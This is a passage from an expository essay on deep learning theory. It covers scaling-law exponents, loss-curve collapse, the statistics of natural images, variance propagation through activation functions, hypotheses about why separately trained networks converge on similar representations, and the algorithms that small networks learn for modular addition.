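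The number of weights N in a transformer of width m and depth ℓ is roughly proportional to m²ℓ. If width and depth grow in proportion, N grows as m³, so the width and depth terms together fall as N^(−1/3). If only the width grows, its term falls as N^(−1/2), but the depth term does not change. A single exponent for "size" therefore applies only to a particular way of making networks larger.

Liu and Gore fitted their formula to the Pythia, Chinchilla and Farseer families of language models. When they let the time exponent vary for four Pythia models, it fell between 0.31 and 0.37. This is good evidence that models in one family, trained on the same text, have similar exponents, but weaker evidence that the text makes no difference. Width and depth varied less in the Pythia models, and Liu and Gore call the results for them less conclusive. They present their proposal as a hypothesis that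 needs more testing.

Liu and Gore's theory seems to conflict with that of Cagnetta and colleagues. If we replace the simple stories with Wikipedia articles, the exponent in Cagnetta and colleagues' theory drops from 0.185 to 0.141. In Liu and Gore's formula, the exponent would stay at 1/3 and only the coefficients would change. Liu and Gore suggest that both theories could be right at different stages of training. The exponent may depend on the data early on, when the network's predictions are spread over many words, and settle at 1/3 once they become sharply peaked.

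The two theories also describe different things. Cagnetta and colleagues vary the amount of text when neither network size nor computation limits performance. Liu and Gore assume that a network reads each token about once, so in their theory more data also means more training steps. To decide between the theories, someone would have to train one architecture on two kinds of text with clearly different values of γ/(2β), continue until the predictions are sharply peaked, and see whether the exponents still differ.

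### When whole curves agree

*Scaling Collapse Reveals Universal Dynamics in Compute-Optimally Trained Neural Networks* (2025) compares the whole loss curves of networks of different sizes, whereas a scaling law compares only their final losses. The researchers gave each size the amount of training that makes best use of the available computation, then rescaled each curve so that both the training computation and the loss equalled 1 at the end. The rescaled curves coincided. When the learning rate decreased during training, the curves differed less between sizes than between random seeds.

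The researchers connect this agreement to scaling laws, and a small calculation shows how the connection could work. Suppose the loss above the floor has one part that depends only on the network's size and another that falls as the cube root of training time. If both parts are equal at the end of training, and x is the fraction of training completed, the rescaled loss above the floor is

(1 + x^(−1/3)) / 2

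This formula doesn't include network size, so every network has a rescaled loss of 1.5 an eighth of the way through training, whether it has a million weights or a billion.

Suppose that one network trained too briefly, so that the time-dependent part makes up three quarters of its final loss above the floor. An eighth of the way through training, its rescaled loss is 0.25 + 0.75 × 2 = 1.75, so it departs from the common curve. The researchers likewise found that the agreement broke down when they scaled training settings badly. A laboratory that kept only its best-tuned runs would not see this breakdown and might overestimate how general the agreement is.

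The class here is different sizes of one kind of network. The researchers found the same effect with several architectures and datasets, but each combination could still have its own curve, shared across sizes. In the calculation above, a family whose time-dependent part fell as the square root of time would collapse just as well onto a different curve.

### The structure of images

Batterman has also applied his ideas to neural networks. In *DNNs, Dataset Statistics, and Correlation Functions*, he and the philosopher James Woodward ask why image classifiers do well on images they did not train on, even though many networks have more weights than training images and could fit almost any set of labels, including random ones. They answer that real images have a special statistical structure, which networks learn to use. Their question bears indirectly on loss curves, because most scaling laws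 track the loss on new images.

Their first example comes from the physicists Daniel Ruderman and William Bialek, who photographed trees, rocks and a stream in a New Jersey park in the 1990s. They measured how much the brightness varied at each spatial frequency k, where a high frequency means fine detail, and found that the variation fell as 1/k^(2−η), with η = 0.19. When Ruderman turned every pixel either black or white, η changed only to 0.20. Averaging over blocks of pixels, much as Kadanoff averaged over blocks of spins, left the distribution of contrasts the same after rescaling.

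Ruderman traced this pattern to the objects in a scene. Two pixels on the same object tend to have similar brightness, and the apparent sizes of objects follow a power law because both their real sizes and their distances vary. He reproduced the pattern with a model in which cardboard shapes of random sizes and shades of gray overlap.

The exponent 0.19 is not the *a* of the earlier derivation. An image has about k² patterns with a frequency below k, so the variance of the i-th pattern falls as i^−0.905. This is slightly too slow for the derivation, which needs a decay exponent above 1. Noam Levi and Yaron Oz found a closer match when they calculated the eigenvalues for several standard image collections, including handwritten digits, clothing and photographs of animals and vehicles. Over a broad middle range, the eigenvalues fell as 1/i^(1+α), where α was no more than 1/2. For uncorrelated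 random noise, they were nearly flat.

Batterman and Woodward conclude that the success of these networks will remain obscure to anyone who looks only "under the hood". They are right that even a complete description of a network's weights would not fully explain its success. A network that labels new photographs correctly would fail on images of random noise, and its weights alone do not explain why the images it receives are photographs rather than noise.

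The eigenvalues can't be the whole explanation either. Levi and Oz also generated random images with the same correlations between pairs of pixels as real images, and therefore the same eigenvalues, but these images don't show dogs or cats. Batterman and Woodward therefore emphasize correlations among three or more pixels. In collections of handwritten digits, they found that correlations between pairs of pixels did little to separate sevens from fours, while correlations among three pixels began to do so. They also cite experiments by Maria Refinetti and colleagues, which suggest that networks learn averages first, then correlations between pairs, and then more complicated ones.

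This explanation identifies a shared cause in the data but does not show that the differences between networks are irrelevant, so it is incomplete by the standard of Batterman and Rice's three questions about fluids. Ruderman's work on objects partly explains why such different images share this structure. Batterman and Woodward also point to evidence that networks do worse on data without the smoothness of ordinary images, which is relevant to why the structure is necessary. They do not offer a derivation that eliminates the details of the networks, and they accept that we still need to explain how networks exploit the statistics.

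A network's architecture can still affect how it responds to a change in the data that leaves the eigenvalues the same. Suppose we shuffle the pixels of every image in a dataset in the same way. The eigenvalues stay the same, because we have only changed the order in which we list the pixels. A *fully connected* network, in which every unit in the first layer receives input from every pixel, should learn just as well as before, since its random starting weights do not favor any arrangement. A convolutional network should do worse, because its small filters now cover pixels from all over the original image.

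### Classes of activation functions

Some results about networks are much closer to renormalization. Daniel Roberts and Sho Yaida present one in *The Principles of Deep Learning Theory* (2022), a book based on research with Boris Hanin. The result concerns the *activation function*, a simple formula that each unit applies to the weighted sum of its inputs. One common activation function, *ReLU*, replaces negative numbers with zero and leaves positive ones unchanged. Another, *tanh*, maps every number to a value between −1 and 1 along an S-shaped curve.

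Consider a very wide, fully connected network that has not started training. Its weights are independent random numbers with a mean of zero, so the weighted sum at each unit adds up many independent terms and has a nearly normal distribution. Let K be the variance of that sum in one layer, and let C be the variance of each weight multiplied by the number of units in the layer. The variance in the next layer is

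K′ = C × (average of σ(z)²)

where σ is the activation function and z is a normal random number with mean 0 and variance K. This formula plays the role of the coarse-graining map, with layers in place of scales.

For ReLU, half of the values of z are negative and contribute nothing, so the average is K/2. If C = 2, then K′ = K, and the variance stays the same in every layer. If C = 2.1, the variance grows by 5 per cent per layer, which makes it about 130 times larger after 100 layers. If C = 1.9, it shrinks to less than 1 per cent of its starting value, also after 100 layers. C is therefore a relevant quantity, and researchers have to tune it much as experimenters tune the temperature of a magnet.

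For tanh, the right value is C = 1. When z is small, tanh(z)² is approximately z² − (2/3)z⁴. The average of z² is K and the average of z⁴ is 3K², so

K′ ≈ K − 2K²

Taking reciprocals gives 1/K′ ≈ 1/K + 2. Each layer adds about 2 to 1/K, so after many layers K is close to 1/(2ℓ), where ℓ is now the number of layers the signal has passed through. After 100 layers, K is about 0.005.

Repeating the calculation for the sine function gives K′ ≈ K − K², so K approaches 1/ℓ, or about 0.01 after 100 layers. The variance is inversely proportional to depth for both tanh and sine, so they have the same exponent, though their prefactors differ. ReLU belongs to a different class, in which the variance stays at its starting value. In a sine network, the starting value has little effect after ten layers, when the variance is 0.084 if it started at 1 and 0.086 if it started at 4.

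This irrelevance demonstration shows that the exponent depends on properties that tanh and sine share, not on their exact shapes. Both functions are zero at zero, have a nonzero slope there, and flatten out on either side. The *sigmoid* function has the same S-shape as tanh but runs from 0 to 1, so it is 1/2 at zero, and the book shows that no choice of C gives it the same behavior.

The demonstration covers the size of signals in very wide networks before training. Roberts and Yaida also study training and find that the corrections for finite width grow with the ratio of depth to width, so the results become less reliable for deep, narrow networks. The recursion leaves out the rescaling that transformers apply to signals as they pass from layer to layer. It also leaves out training data, so it cannot give the exponent of a scaling law. A ReLU network and a tanh network belong to different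 classes here, but the calculation doesn't rule out similar loss curves when they train on the same images.

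## Why different networks form similar representations

Two networks can have identical loss curves and different representations, as the pair of two-weight networks did, so explaining why networks share a loss curve doesn't explain why they share representations. Still, separately trained networks often represent their inputs in similar ways. In *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, Huh, Cheung and colleagues (2024) proposed that this is part of a general trend in which networks with different objectives and data, even data as different as pictures and text, are converging on "a shared statistical model of reality". The name comes from Plato's cave, where prisoners see only the shadows of real things, and pictures and text correspond to the shadows.

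The hypothesis is about a class of systems, and people define that class differently. *A Unifying Framework for Concept-Based Representational Similarity* (2026) presents it as a claim about all methods of learning representations. Huh and colleagues limit their argument to systems that do well on many tasks. A network that only predicts the structure of proteins might share little with one that only keeps a car in its lane.

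The hypothesis also claims both that capable models are becoming more alike and that they are approaching a model of the world that produced their data. The first claim could be true without the second.

### Comparing representations

Huh and colleagues compare networks by which inputs each one represents similarly. Researchers can't compare two networks unit by unit, because the networks may have different numbers of units, and a given unit in one has no particular counterpart in the other. For each network, Huh and colleagues take the dot product of the representations of every pair of inputs, which gives a table called a *kernel*. Rotating all of a network's representations together doesn't change this table.

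One way to score the similarity of two networks is to list each input's nearest neighbors in each network and measure how much the lists overlap. If four of a beach photograph's ten nearest neighbors in one network are also among its ten nearest in the other, the score for that photograph is 0.4.

They used this method to compare 78 vision models with various architectures, objectives and training data. Models that did well on more of a standard set of tasks agreed more with each other than the weak models did. They then compared vision models with language models by giving the vision models pictures from Wikipedia and the language models the captions. The better a language model was at predicting text, the more its neighbors matched those in the vision models. More detailed captions also increased the match.

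The agreement score between language and vision reached only about 0.16, where 1 would be perfect. With lists of ten neighbors, that is an average of 1.6 shared neighbors. Unrelated lists drawn from 1,024 pictures would have an expected score of 10/1,023, or about 0.01, so the match is much better than chance but far from complete. Huh and colleagues leave open whether the gap between 0.16 and 1 is noise or a real difference that needs explaining.

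### Tasks, capacity and simplicity

Huh and colleagues suggest three causes of convergence, each of which would explain why networks as a class form similar representations. One is the number of tasks a network must perform. A network that only has to distinguish cats from dogs can ignore color and position. If it also has to identify colors and locate the animals, it must keep more information, and fewer representations will work. Models that can do many tasks should therefore have more similar representations.

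This could explain why capable models keep the same information, but not why their representations place the same inputs close together. Stretching a representation in one direction can change which inputs are closest to each other, but a later layer can undo the stretching, so the network can still do all the same tasks, however many there are.

Another proposed cause is capacity. If one representation is best, larger networks are more likely to approximate it closely, whereas small networks may each find a different rough approximation. This would explain why agreement increases with size. But if two representations were equally good, larger networks could get closer to one or the other without getting closer to each other.

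The remaining cause is a bias towards simple solutions. Huh and colleagues argue that training favors simple solutions, and does so more strongly in larger networks. This could keep larger networks from becoming less alike, even though they can fit the same data in more ways. Engineers produce some of this bias deliberately, for example by penalizing large weights (*weight decay*), and the rest arises without any explicit penalty. Unlike the number of tasks, such a bias could favor one of several representations that do every task equally well. It would lead networks to similar representations if the same representation were simplest for all of them, but Huh and colleagues do not prove that it is.

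### Similarity from co-occurrence

They do prove a result about an idealized world. This world is a sequence of separate events, and each kind of data records events one-to-one, so every event has exactly one picture and one description. A *contrastive* learner receives pairs of observations and learns to tell pairs that occurred close together in time from random pairs. To do this well, it needs to know how much more often two observations occur together than they would by chance. The logarithm of that ratio is their *pointwise mutual information*, or PMI:

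PMI(a, b) = ln [P(a, b) / (P(a) P(b))]

Suppose snow and gloves each appear in 10 per cent of short stretches of time. If they were unrelated, they would appear together in 1 per cent. If they instead appear together in 4 per cent, their PMI is ln 4, or about 1.39.

Huh and colleagues show that, if the world is smooth enough, the learner's loss is lowest when the dot product of any two representations equals the PMI of the events they represent, plus a constant. Underlying events such as snow and gloves occur together equally often whether a model receives pictures of them or the words, so a vision model and a language model have the same kernel, apart from the constant.

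This irrelevance demonstration shows that the kind of data makes no difference, as long as both learners have enough data and reach their lowest loss. It also specifies the kernel, so it can explain why one such learner ends up with its kernel as well as why two learners agree. It doesn't describe the path that either learner took.

Real data do not record events one-to-one. A caption might use "snow" for both powder and slush, and no photograph conveys Huh and colleagues' example sentence, "I believe in the freedom of speech". They suggest that models trained on two kinds of data can agree only as far as the data share information. The better match with detailed captions fits this suggestion. They also found that arranging colors by how often they appear together in pictures gives roughly the same result as arranging them by how often their names appear together in text, and that both arrangements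 resemble the way people perceive colors.

*The Representational Alignment Hypothesis* (2026) accepts that representations align but objects that they cannot converge to a probability distribution over events. The proof suggests a reply, because its learners converge to a kernel that encodes certain facts about the distribution. These facts cover only how often pairs of events occur together, which is much less than the word "reality" implies.

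*The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) raises another objection, that correlations between networks cannot settle what the networks represent. Suppose ten networks all have a unit that responds to snow and also to white sand. We can't tell from their agreement whether the unit represents snow and sometimes makes mistakes, or represents anything white and powdery. This objection applies to the claim about reality, not to the claim that networks agree.

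### Why months form a circle

PMI can also explain the shape of a representation. Many language models arrange the months of the year in a circle. *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations* (Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues, 2026) derives this circle for *word embeddings*, simple models that give each word a vector based only on which words appear near each other.

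They assume that how strongly two months are associated in text depends only on the time between them. January and March are then as closely associated as June and August, and December is as close to January as January is to February. In a table of these associations for all twelve months, each row is the row above it shifted by one place. The eigenvectors of any such table are waves around the year. If the association weakens steadily with time, the most important eigenvectors are a cosine and a sine that each complete one cycle per year. Together they place month number j at a point proportional to

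(cos(2πj/12), sin(2πj/12))

The points for the twelve months lie on a circle, with December next to January, and faster waves add smaller ripples to it. Karkada and colleagues found the predicted shape in word embeddings trained on Wikipedia and inside a large language model. The derivation covers only the embeddings, so the evidence for the language model is the close match between the predicted and observed shapes.

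When they removed every sentence that mentioned two months together, the circle remained, as long as the embeddings had a moderate number of dimensions. They attribute this to the many other words whose use varies with the season. For example, if "snow" appears near both December and January, this helps keep the embeddings of the two months close together even when the months never share a sentence.

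This is a common-feature explanation, in which different models have a circle of months because the text they learn from has the same symmetry. It also applies to each model separately, but it doesn't determine how a particular model's circle is oriented across its thousands of units.

### Random weights that average out

Networks with different random starting weights can form similar representations because, in a very wide layer, the effects of those weights on the kernel can average out. Simon and colleagues mention this argument for *random features*, where a layer's weights stay at their random starting values.

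Suppose each unit multiplies the input by random weights, adds up the results, and outputs +1 if the sum is positive and −1 if it is negative. Take two inputs separated by an angle of θ degrees. If the weights favor no direction, a unit gives the two inputs different signs with probability θ/180. The average product of its two outputs is therefore

1 − 2θ/180

For an angle of 60 degrees, this is 1/3. In a layer with 100 units, the actual average typically differs from 1/3 by about 0.09, and in a layer with 10,000 units by about 0.009. Two wide layers with different seeds therefore have nearly the same kernel, even if no unit in one resembles any unit in the other.

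This calculation explains why the seed makes little difference to the kernel, and even less difference in wider layers. We would need one unit's weights to explain why that unit outputs +1 for an input. The calculation holds only if the weights are independent, and training usually makes them dependent.

### Noise that removes the starting differences

In *Proof of a perfect platonic representation hypothesis*, Ziyin and Chuang (2025) prove a result for networks whose weights do change during training. Each network is a stack of weight matrices without activation functions, placed between fixed matrices that represent the rest of the architecture. Two networks can differ in width, depth, starting weights and fixed matrices, and one can receive an invertible linear transformation of the other's inputs. The target outputs contain random noise that doesn't depend on the input.

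The proof concerns *stochastic gradient descent* (SGD), which calculates each step from one or a few examples instead of the whole dataset. Ziyin and Chuang approximate its effect by adding to the loss a small penalty for large gradients on individual examples. When two networks minimize this new objective, every layer of one has the same representation as every layer of the other, apart from rotation and scale. Almost none of the solutions that minimize the original loss have this property.

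We can see how noise helps by placing two copies of the two-weight network side by side. The input is now a pair of numbers, and the network has to double each one. The first number passes through weights a₁ and b₁ and the second through a₂ and b₂, so any weights with a₁b₁ = 2 and a₂b₂ = 2 are correct. The representation of an input (x₁, x₂) is (a₁x₁, a₂x₂).

Suppose network A starts with a₁ = 2 and a₂ = 0.5, network B starts with these values swapped, and each *b* starts at 1 divided by its *a*. Without noise, A settles at a₁ = 2.12 and a₂ = 0.94, and B settles at 0.94 and 2.12. Both double their inputs correctly, but the same input can have a different nearest neighbor in each network's representation. For example, let the inputs be P = (0, 0), Q = (1, 0) and R = (0, 1.5). In A's representation, Q is 2.12 from P and R is 1.41 away, so R is closer to P. In B's, the distances are 0.94 and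 3.18, so Q is closer.

Now suppose the targets are noisy. For an input of 1, let *e* be the error in the output and η the step size. One step changes *a* by −2ηeb and *b* by −2ηea. Multiplying out gives

new (a² − b²) = (1 − 4η²e²) × old (a² − b²)

Every error therefore shrinks the imbalance between the two weights, provided the step is small enough. Without noise, the errors soon disappear and most of the imbalance remains, but noise keeps producing errors, so the imbalance keeps shrinking. If the step size is 0.1 and the errors are about 0.5, each step removes 1 per cent of the imbalance, and less than 1 per cent is left after 500 steps. Since *a* times *b* has to stay near 2, all the weights in both networks end up near 1.41. In both networks, Q is now 1.41 from P and R is 2.12 from P, so both have the same neighbors.

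A and B agree because their starting imbalances shrink with each step, much as skewness shrinks when we add random numbers. But this convergence does not explain how A reached its representation. A's first weight started at 2 and fell, while its second started at 0.5 and rose. In B, the first weight rose and the second fell.

Suppose a third network, C, starts with the same weights as A but trains on targets without noise. It ends up with 2.12 and 0.94, which differs from the other two. The explanation of why A and B match partly accounts for this, since C lacked the noise that would have removed its imbalance. But it doesn't explain why C has 2.12 and 0.94 rather than the reverse. For that we need to know C's starting weights, even though starting weights are irrelevant to why A and B match.

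Ziyin and Chuang identify several other reasons their networks' representations can fail to agree. Weight decay makes a representation depend on which version of the inputs the network received. Transforming the target outputs also changes the representation, and information found in only one network's data can change it too. Engineers often use weight decay, so the theorem alone probably doesn't explain why practical networks agree.

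They also argue that none of the causes Huh and colleagues suggest applies to the proof. The networks do not learn many tasks, and all the competing solutions compute the same function, so none is simpler or has more capacity than another. That is right if simplicity means simplicity of the function. But Huh and colleagues introduced simplicity bias partly to explain why networks that compute the same outputs would have the same internal representations, and in this proof SGD's bias toward certain solutions explains this.

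### The same picture from the same noise

A *diffusion model* makes a picture by starting with random noise and removing it in many small steps. In *The Emergence of Reproducibility and Generalizability in Diffusion Models*, Zhang and colleagues (2023) gave models with different architectures the same 10,000 samples of starting noise. When the steps add no further randomness, different models can turn the same noise into nearly the same picture. Models with similar architectures produced more closely matching pictures.

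*A Random Matrix Theory Perspective on the Consistency of Diffusion Models* (2026) finds that Gaussian statistics, meaning the average of the training images and how their pixels vary together, already account for much of this agreement. It is easiest to see why if each picture has only one pixel. Suppose the brightness of that pixel follows a bell curve with a mean of 100 and a standard deviation of 20. An ideal diffusion model without further randomness turns a noise value *z* into a brightness of

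100 + 20z

so noise of 1.5 becomes a brightness of 130. If another model trains on different pictures of the same kind and learns a standard deviation of 20.4, it turns the same noise into 130.6. The two models agree because both learned nearly the same mean and spread.

A diffusion model starts from noise in the pixels, and training cannot rotate pixel space. Some other image generators start from a vector in a space that the model learns. Two such models could learn rotated versions of the same space, in which case the same starting vector would give different pictures.

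The result explains why models share a mapping from noise to pictures. It doesn't show that they share internal representations, because A and B already gave the same outputs before noise made their representations agree. What the models have in common also doesn't explain why one of them drew a slightly different ear on the same dog.

### When the measure creates the agreement

We need to know how much representations agree before explaining why they do. *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) shows that some common measures of similarity give higher scores to larger networks even when the representations are unrelated.

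One such measure, *centered kernel alignment* (CKA), compares two networks' whole tables of dot products. Suppose each network represents n inputs by d independent random numbers. Random vectors in many dimensions are nearly perpendicular, so in both tables each input is similar to itself and to almost nothing else. The tables look alike for this reason alone, and the expected score is about

d / (n + d)

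With 1,024 inputs and 1,024 dimensions, unrelated networks would have a similarity score of about 0.5, rising to about 0.89 with eight times as many dimensions. Real representations are less random than these figures assume, but Gröger and colleagues show that extra dimensions inflate their scores too.

Researchers often compare every layer of one network with every layer of the other and report the best match. Selecting the best match accounts for part of the apparent agreement between deep networks, because they have more pairs of layers to choose from. Two networks with two layers each have four pairs, while two networks with 24 layers each have 576. If the scores were independent and followed a bell curve, the best of four would on average be about one standard deviation above the mean, and the best of 576 about three.

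To correct for both effects, Gröger and colleagues shuffle the captions so that they no longer match their pictures, recalculate the scores, and repeat this many times. They set the zero point at the level that only about 5 per cent of shuffled scores exceed. When the original comparison used the best pair of layers, they also search for the best pair after each shuffle.

They applied this correction to 204 pairs of vision and language models. It lowered the correlation between a language model's ability and its CKA score from 0.86 to 0.45, and afterwards they found no systematic increase with size. But when they measured similarity by the overlap between lists of nearest neighbors, the correlation stayed near 0.85. Huh and colleagues used this second measure for their main comparisons, so much of their evidence still holds.

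Gröger and colleagues conclude that the same inputs are neighbors in different models, but the distances between inputs differ. They call this the *Aristotelian* Representation Hypothesis and describe it as a refinement of the Platonic one. If two networks have the same overall geometry, each input must have the same neighbors in both, but inputs can also have the same neighbors when the overall geometry differs.

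The PMI argument and Ziyin and Chuang's theorem both predict that whole kernels will match in ideal conditions, which is more agreement than Gröger and colleagues found. Conditions are not ideal in practice, but neither result explains why agreement about neighbors would then hold up better than agreement about distances. Gröger and colleagues consider that an open question. The random-feature argument also shows why the correction is needed. Extra width can make networks more alike, but it can also raise the scores of networks that have nothing in common.

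### One best representation or overlapping constraints

In *The Umwelt Representation Hypothesis*, Bosch, Sommers and colleagues (2026) object to the Platonic hypothesis's explanation, not to the measurements. "Umwelt" is a term for the world as a particular animal perceives it. A bee's includes ultraviolet light but not red. They argue that the Platonic hypothesis presupposes a single best way to represent the world and treats every departure from it as noise or failure. In their view, systems form similar representations where they share constraints, such as senses, training data, tasks and architecture, and differ systematically where their constraints differ.

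Bosch and colleagues cite many systematic differences. Most conventionally trained vision networks rely more on texture to recognize objects, while people rely more on shape. A network that learns to recognize dog breeds detects different features from one that learns to find tumors, but neither is a worse model of the world than the other. They also point out that researchers have mostly compared networks trained on photographs people took, using categories people named. Such networks might form similar representations because they all have a human-like Umwelt.

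This worry is partly about selection, because researchers chose which networks to compare. But unlike the test given to children at the door, which only selected them, human-made data also affect what each network learns. Training the networks on recordings of bat calls instead of photographs would change them. Bosch and colleagues therefore propose a common-feature explanation for a narrower class of networks.

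Huh and colleagues already accept that researchers' preferences may push models towards human-like representations, that specialized systems may not converge, and that the representations of models with different information can match only up to a limit. With these concessions, both hypotheses predict that the representations of a network trained on ultraviolet images would only partly match those of one trained on ordinary photographs.

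A better test would give large networks the same information but different, equally broad sets of tasks. The results would support Huh and colleagues if the networks' agreement kept increasing with size until the differences between the task sets hardly mattered. They would support Bosch and colleagues if the networks formed separate groups, with close agreement only inside each group. Researchers would have to compare networks across groups as well as within them because, as Ziyin and Chuang point out, network A could agree with B, and C could agree with D, while the two pairs disagreed with each other.

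### Similar representations, different answers

Networks may behave differently even where their representations agree. *Adversarially robust* image classifiers are trained on images altered slightly to cause mistakes. Research by Haydn Jones and colleagues suggested that robust classifiers for the same task end up very similar, whatever their architecture or random seed. Klabunde, Caspari and Lemmerich (2025) tested this claim in *Revisiting the Relation Between Robustness and Universality*.

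Klabunde and colleagues confirmed, using four measures, that more robust networks had more similar representations on ImageNet1k, a large collection of photographs. On two smaller collections, most of the measures showed no reliable trend. Similarity between robust networks therefore depends on the data, and the claim is too broad when applied to all robust classifiers.

Even on ImageNet1k, pairs of networks gave the same label to fewer ordinary images as robustness increased. On three of the four measures, their representations were slightly more similar for images they labeled differently than for images they labeled the same.

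Klabunde and colleagues traced the disagreement to the final layer, which turns a representation into a label. They removed this layer from the most robust networks, trained a new one on top of each unchanged representation, and found that most pairs of networks agreed more often. The new layers were less accurate than the old ones, which would normally make networks agree less, so a loss of accuracy can't explain the original disagreement. They suggest that the original final layers didn't have time to converge, because the representations below them became similar only late in training.

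Similar representations can explain only some of how networks behave. Suppose two robust networks have nearly the same representation of a photograph, but one labels it a wolf and the other a husky. The similarity doesn't explain why they disagree, and neither does whatever caused it. To explain the label "husky", a researcher would have to examine the final layer of the network that produced it.

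## Why networks trained on modular addition share an algorithm but not a circuit

Modular addition, which works like adding hours on a clock face, involves so few sums that researchers can run a small network on every one and check an explanation of its answers in full. Nobody can show an image classifier every possible photograph, so it is hard to be sure how it tells wolves from huskies. Researchers can also train hundreds of small networks on modular addition and test whether they all work in the same way.

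*Modular addition* means adding two whole numbers, dividing by a fixed number p (the modulus), and keeping the remainder. With p = 7, the numbers run from 0 to 6, and 5 + 4 is 2 because 9 leaves a remainder of 2. The full table has p² sums, or 12,769 for p = 113. Researchers usually train a network on part of the table and test it on the rest. Under some settings, the network memorizes the training sums but gets the others wrong, then much later starts to get them right, often suddenly. Researchers call this delayed improvement *grokking*, and they examined the internal workings of these networks partly to understand it.

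### Adding numbers by adding angles

Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, reverse-engineered small transformers that had learned modular addition. These networks turn numbers into angles. At frequency k, the number a becomes the angle 2πka/p, so counting from 0 to p goes around the circle k times. Adding two angles then adds the numbers, and whole turns drop out just as multiples of p do. Each candidate answer c gets the score

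score(c) = Σₖ cos(2πk(a + b − c)/p)

where the sum runs over the few frequencies the network uses. If c is the right answer, a + b − c is a multiple of p and every cosine equals 1. Nanda and colleagues confirmed this account by inspecting the weights and activations and by deleting parts of the computation at chosen frequencies.

For p = 7, a = 5 and b = 4, the scores are:

| Candidate c | Frequency 1 | Frequencies 1 and 2 | Frequencies 1, 2 and 3 |
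|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.223 | −1.123 | −0.5 |
| 1 | 0.623 | 0.401 | −0.5 |
| **2** | **1** | **2** | **3** |
| 3 | 0.623 | 0.401 | −0.5 |
| 4 | −0.223 | −1.123 | −0.5 |
| 5 | −0.901 | −0.277 | −0.5 |
| 6 | −0.901 | −0.277 | −0.5 |

One frequency is enough to give the correct answer, 2, the highest score, but only by a margin of 0.377. Adding frequency 2 widens the margin to 1.599, because 1 and 3 are close to the answer on one circle but further from it on the other. With all three frequencies, the margin is 3.5 and the wrong answers all have the same score.

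It makes no difference which frequency a network starts with. Frequency 2 alone gives the same seven scores as frequency 1, in a different order, and any two of the three frequencies give a lead of 1.599.

Nanda and colleagues explain how a particular network gets from 5 and 4 to 2. Their explanation answers the question about that one network very thoroughly, but a network with another seed or architecture might add differently.

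### Clocks and pizzas

Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Clock and the Pizza*, found that some do. They trained two kinds of one-layer transformer on addition with p = 59. Transformers use an operation called *attention*, which normally weights each position according to the input. They left attention unchanged in one kind of network and fixed these weights in the other, so that attention could only add up what it received.

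Both kinds of network usually placed the numbers around circles. A network with normal attention can multiply the coordinates of its two inputs and add their angles using the identity cos(x + y) = cos x cos y − sin x sin y. Zhong and colleagues called this the *Clock*. In networks with fixed attention, they found a different procedure, the *Pizza*, which takes the midpoint of the two inputs and doubles its angle.

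In the Pizza with p = 7 and frequency 1, neighboring numbers are 51.4 degrees apart on the circle. The number 5 is at 257.1 degrees and 4 is at 205.7, so their midpoint is at 231.4. Doubling that angle gives 462.9 degrees, or 102.9 after subtracting a full turn, which is where 2 is. The numbers 1 and 1 also add up to 2. Their midpoint is on the opposite side of the circle, at 51.4 degrees, but doubling that angle also gives 102.9.

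A midpoint can be close to the center of the circle, though, and then the Pizza gives a weak signal. Its scores at each frequency are the Clock's scores multiplied by

|cos(πk(a − b)/p)|

For 5 and 4 this factor is 0.90, but for 6 and 3, which have the same sum, it is 0.22, so the right answer's lead shrinks from 0.34 to 0.08. A Clock network has the same lead, 0.377, for both pairs. The Pizza network can make up for the small lead with a second frequency, since at frequency 2 the factor for 6 and 3 is 0.90.

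Zhong and colleagues used this difference to identify a network's procedure from its scores. Their measure is near 0 if the score of the right answer depends only on the gap between a and b, and near 1 if the gap hardly matters. It was 0.17 for their example network with fixed attention and 0.85 for the one with normal attention. When they isolated single circles in the fixed-attention network, the Pizza formula accounted for about 99 per cent of the variation in its scores and the Clock formula for about 75 per cent.

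Among networks trained with attention set between the two extremes, the procedure changed fairly sharply from Pizza to Clock as attention became less fixed. In wider networks, the change came at a less fixed setting. So which procedure a network learns depends on its architecture, and some networks may mix the two.

The main graphs alone make these networks look more uniform than they are, because they include only networks that reached perfect accuracy and whose *embeddings* (the vectors a network learns for its inputs) formed nearly perfect circles. Only 34 per cent of the one-layer transformers passed the test for circles, and between 6 and 12 per cent of those with two to four layers. The test was strict, so a network that failed it might still have used waves of some kind.

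Knowing that a network doubles an angle also doesn't explain how it does so. Zhong and colleagues checked the doubling by trying every input. They gave a simple method based on the approximation |cos t| − |sin t| ≈ cos 2t, but noted that real networks use something more complicated. The approximation is exact at 0, 45 and 90 degrees but gives 0.54 instead of 0.71 at 22.5. *Modular addition without black-boxes* (Yip, Agrawal and colleagues, 2024) describes the layer as computing a numerical integral, with many units each contributing a small part.

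### From a family of circuits to one algorithm

A *circuit* is a set of units and weights inside a network that together carry out some computation. In *A Toy Model of Universality*, Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023) proposed that networks draw their circuits from a shared family, but that different networks can use different members of it. Their proposal covers modular addition and operations with a similar structure, such as performing one rearrangement of a list after another. A network represents each input as a matrix, multiplies the matrices, and compares the product with each candidate answer. Mathematicians can list the basic sets of matrices that work for a given operation. For modular addition these are rotations, with one set for each frequency.

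The list determines which circuits a network could learn. Each run learned some of them, but Chughtai and colleagues found that the selection and order seemed arbitrary, so they considered the evidence for universality mixed.

Dashiell Stander and colleagues later examined networks trained on rearrangements of lists under the same conditions and found a different kind of circuit, based on *cosets*. For addition modulo 6, the cosets {0, 3}, {1, 4} and {2, 5} group the numbers by remainder when divided by 3. This suggested that networks might not share even a family of circuits across tasks, and Clocks and Pizzas suggested that they did not share one within modular addition.

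McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025) replied in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* that all these circuits carry out one algorithm. It resembles the Chinese Remainder Theorem, which lets us identify a number from its remainders. Suppose a number below 91 leaves a remainder of 3 after division by 7 and 10 after division by 13. The first remainder narrows it down to 3, 10, 17 and so on, the second narrows it down to 10, 23, 36 and so on, and only 10 is on both lists.

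A prime modulus has no such exact groups, but a wave can pick out an approximate one. In the example with p = 7, frequency 1 gives positive scores to 1, 2 and 3, and frequency 2 to 2, 5 and 6, which are neighbors on that frequency's circle. Only 2 is in both groups. McCracken and colleagues call these groups *approximate cosets*, and the algorithm they describe narrows down the answer by combining several frequencies this way.

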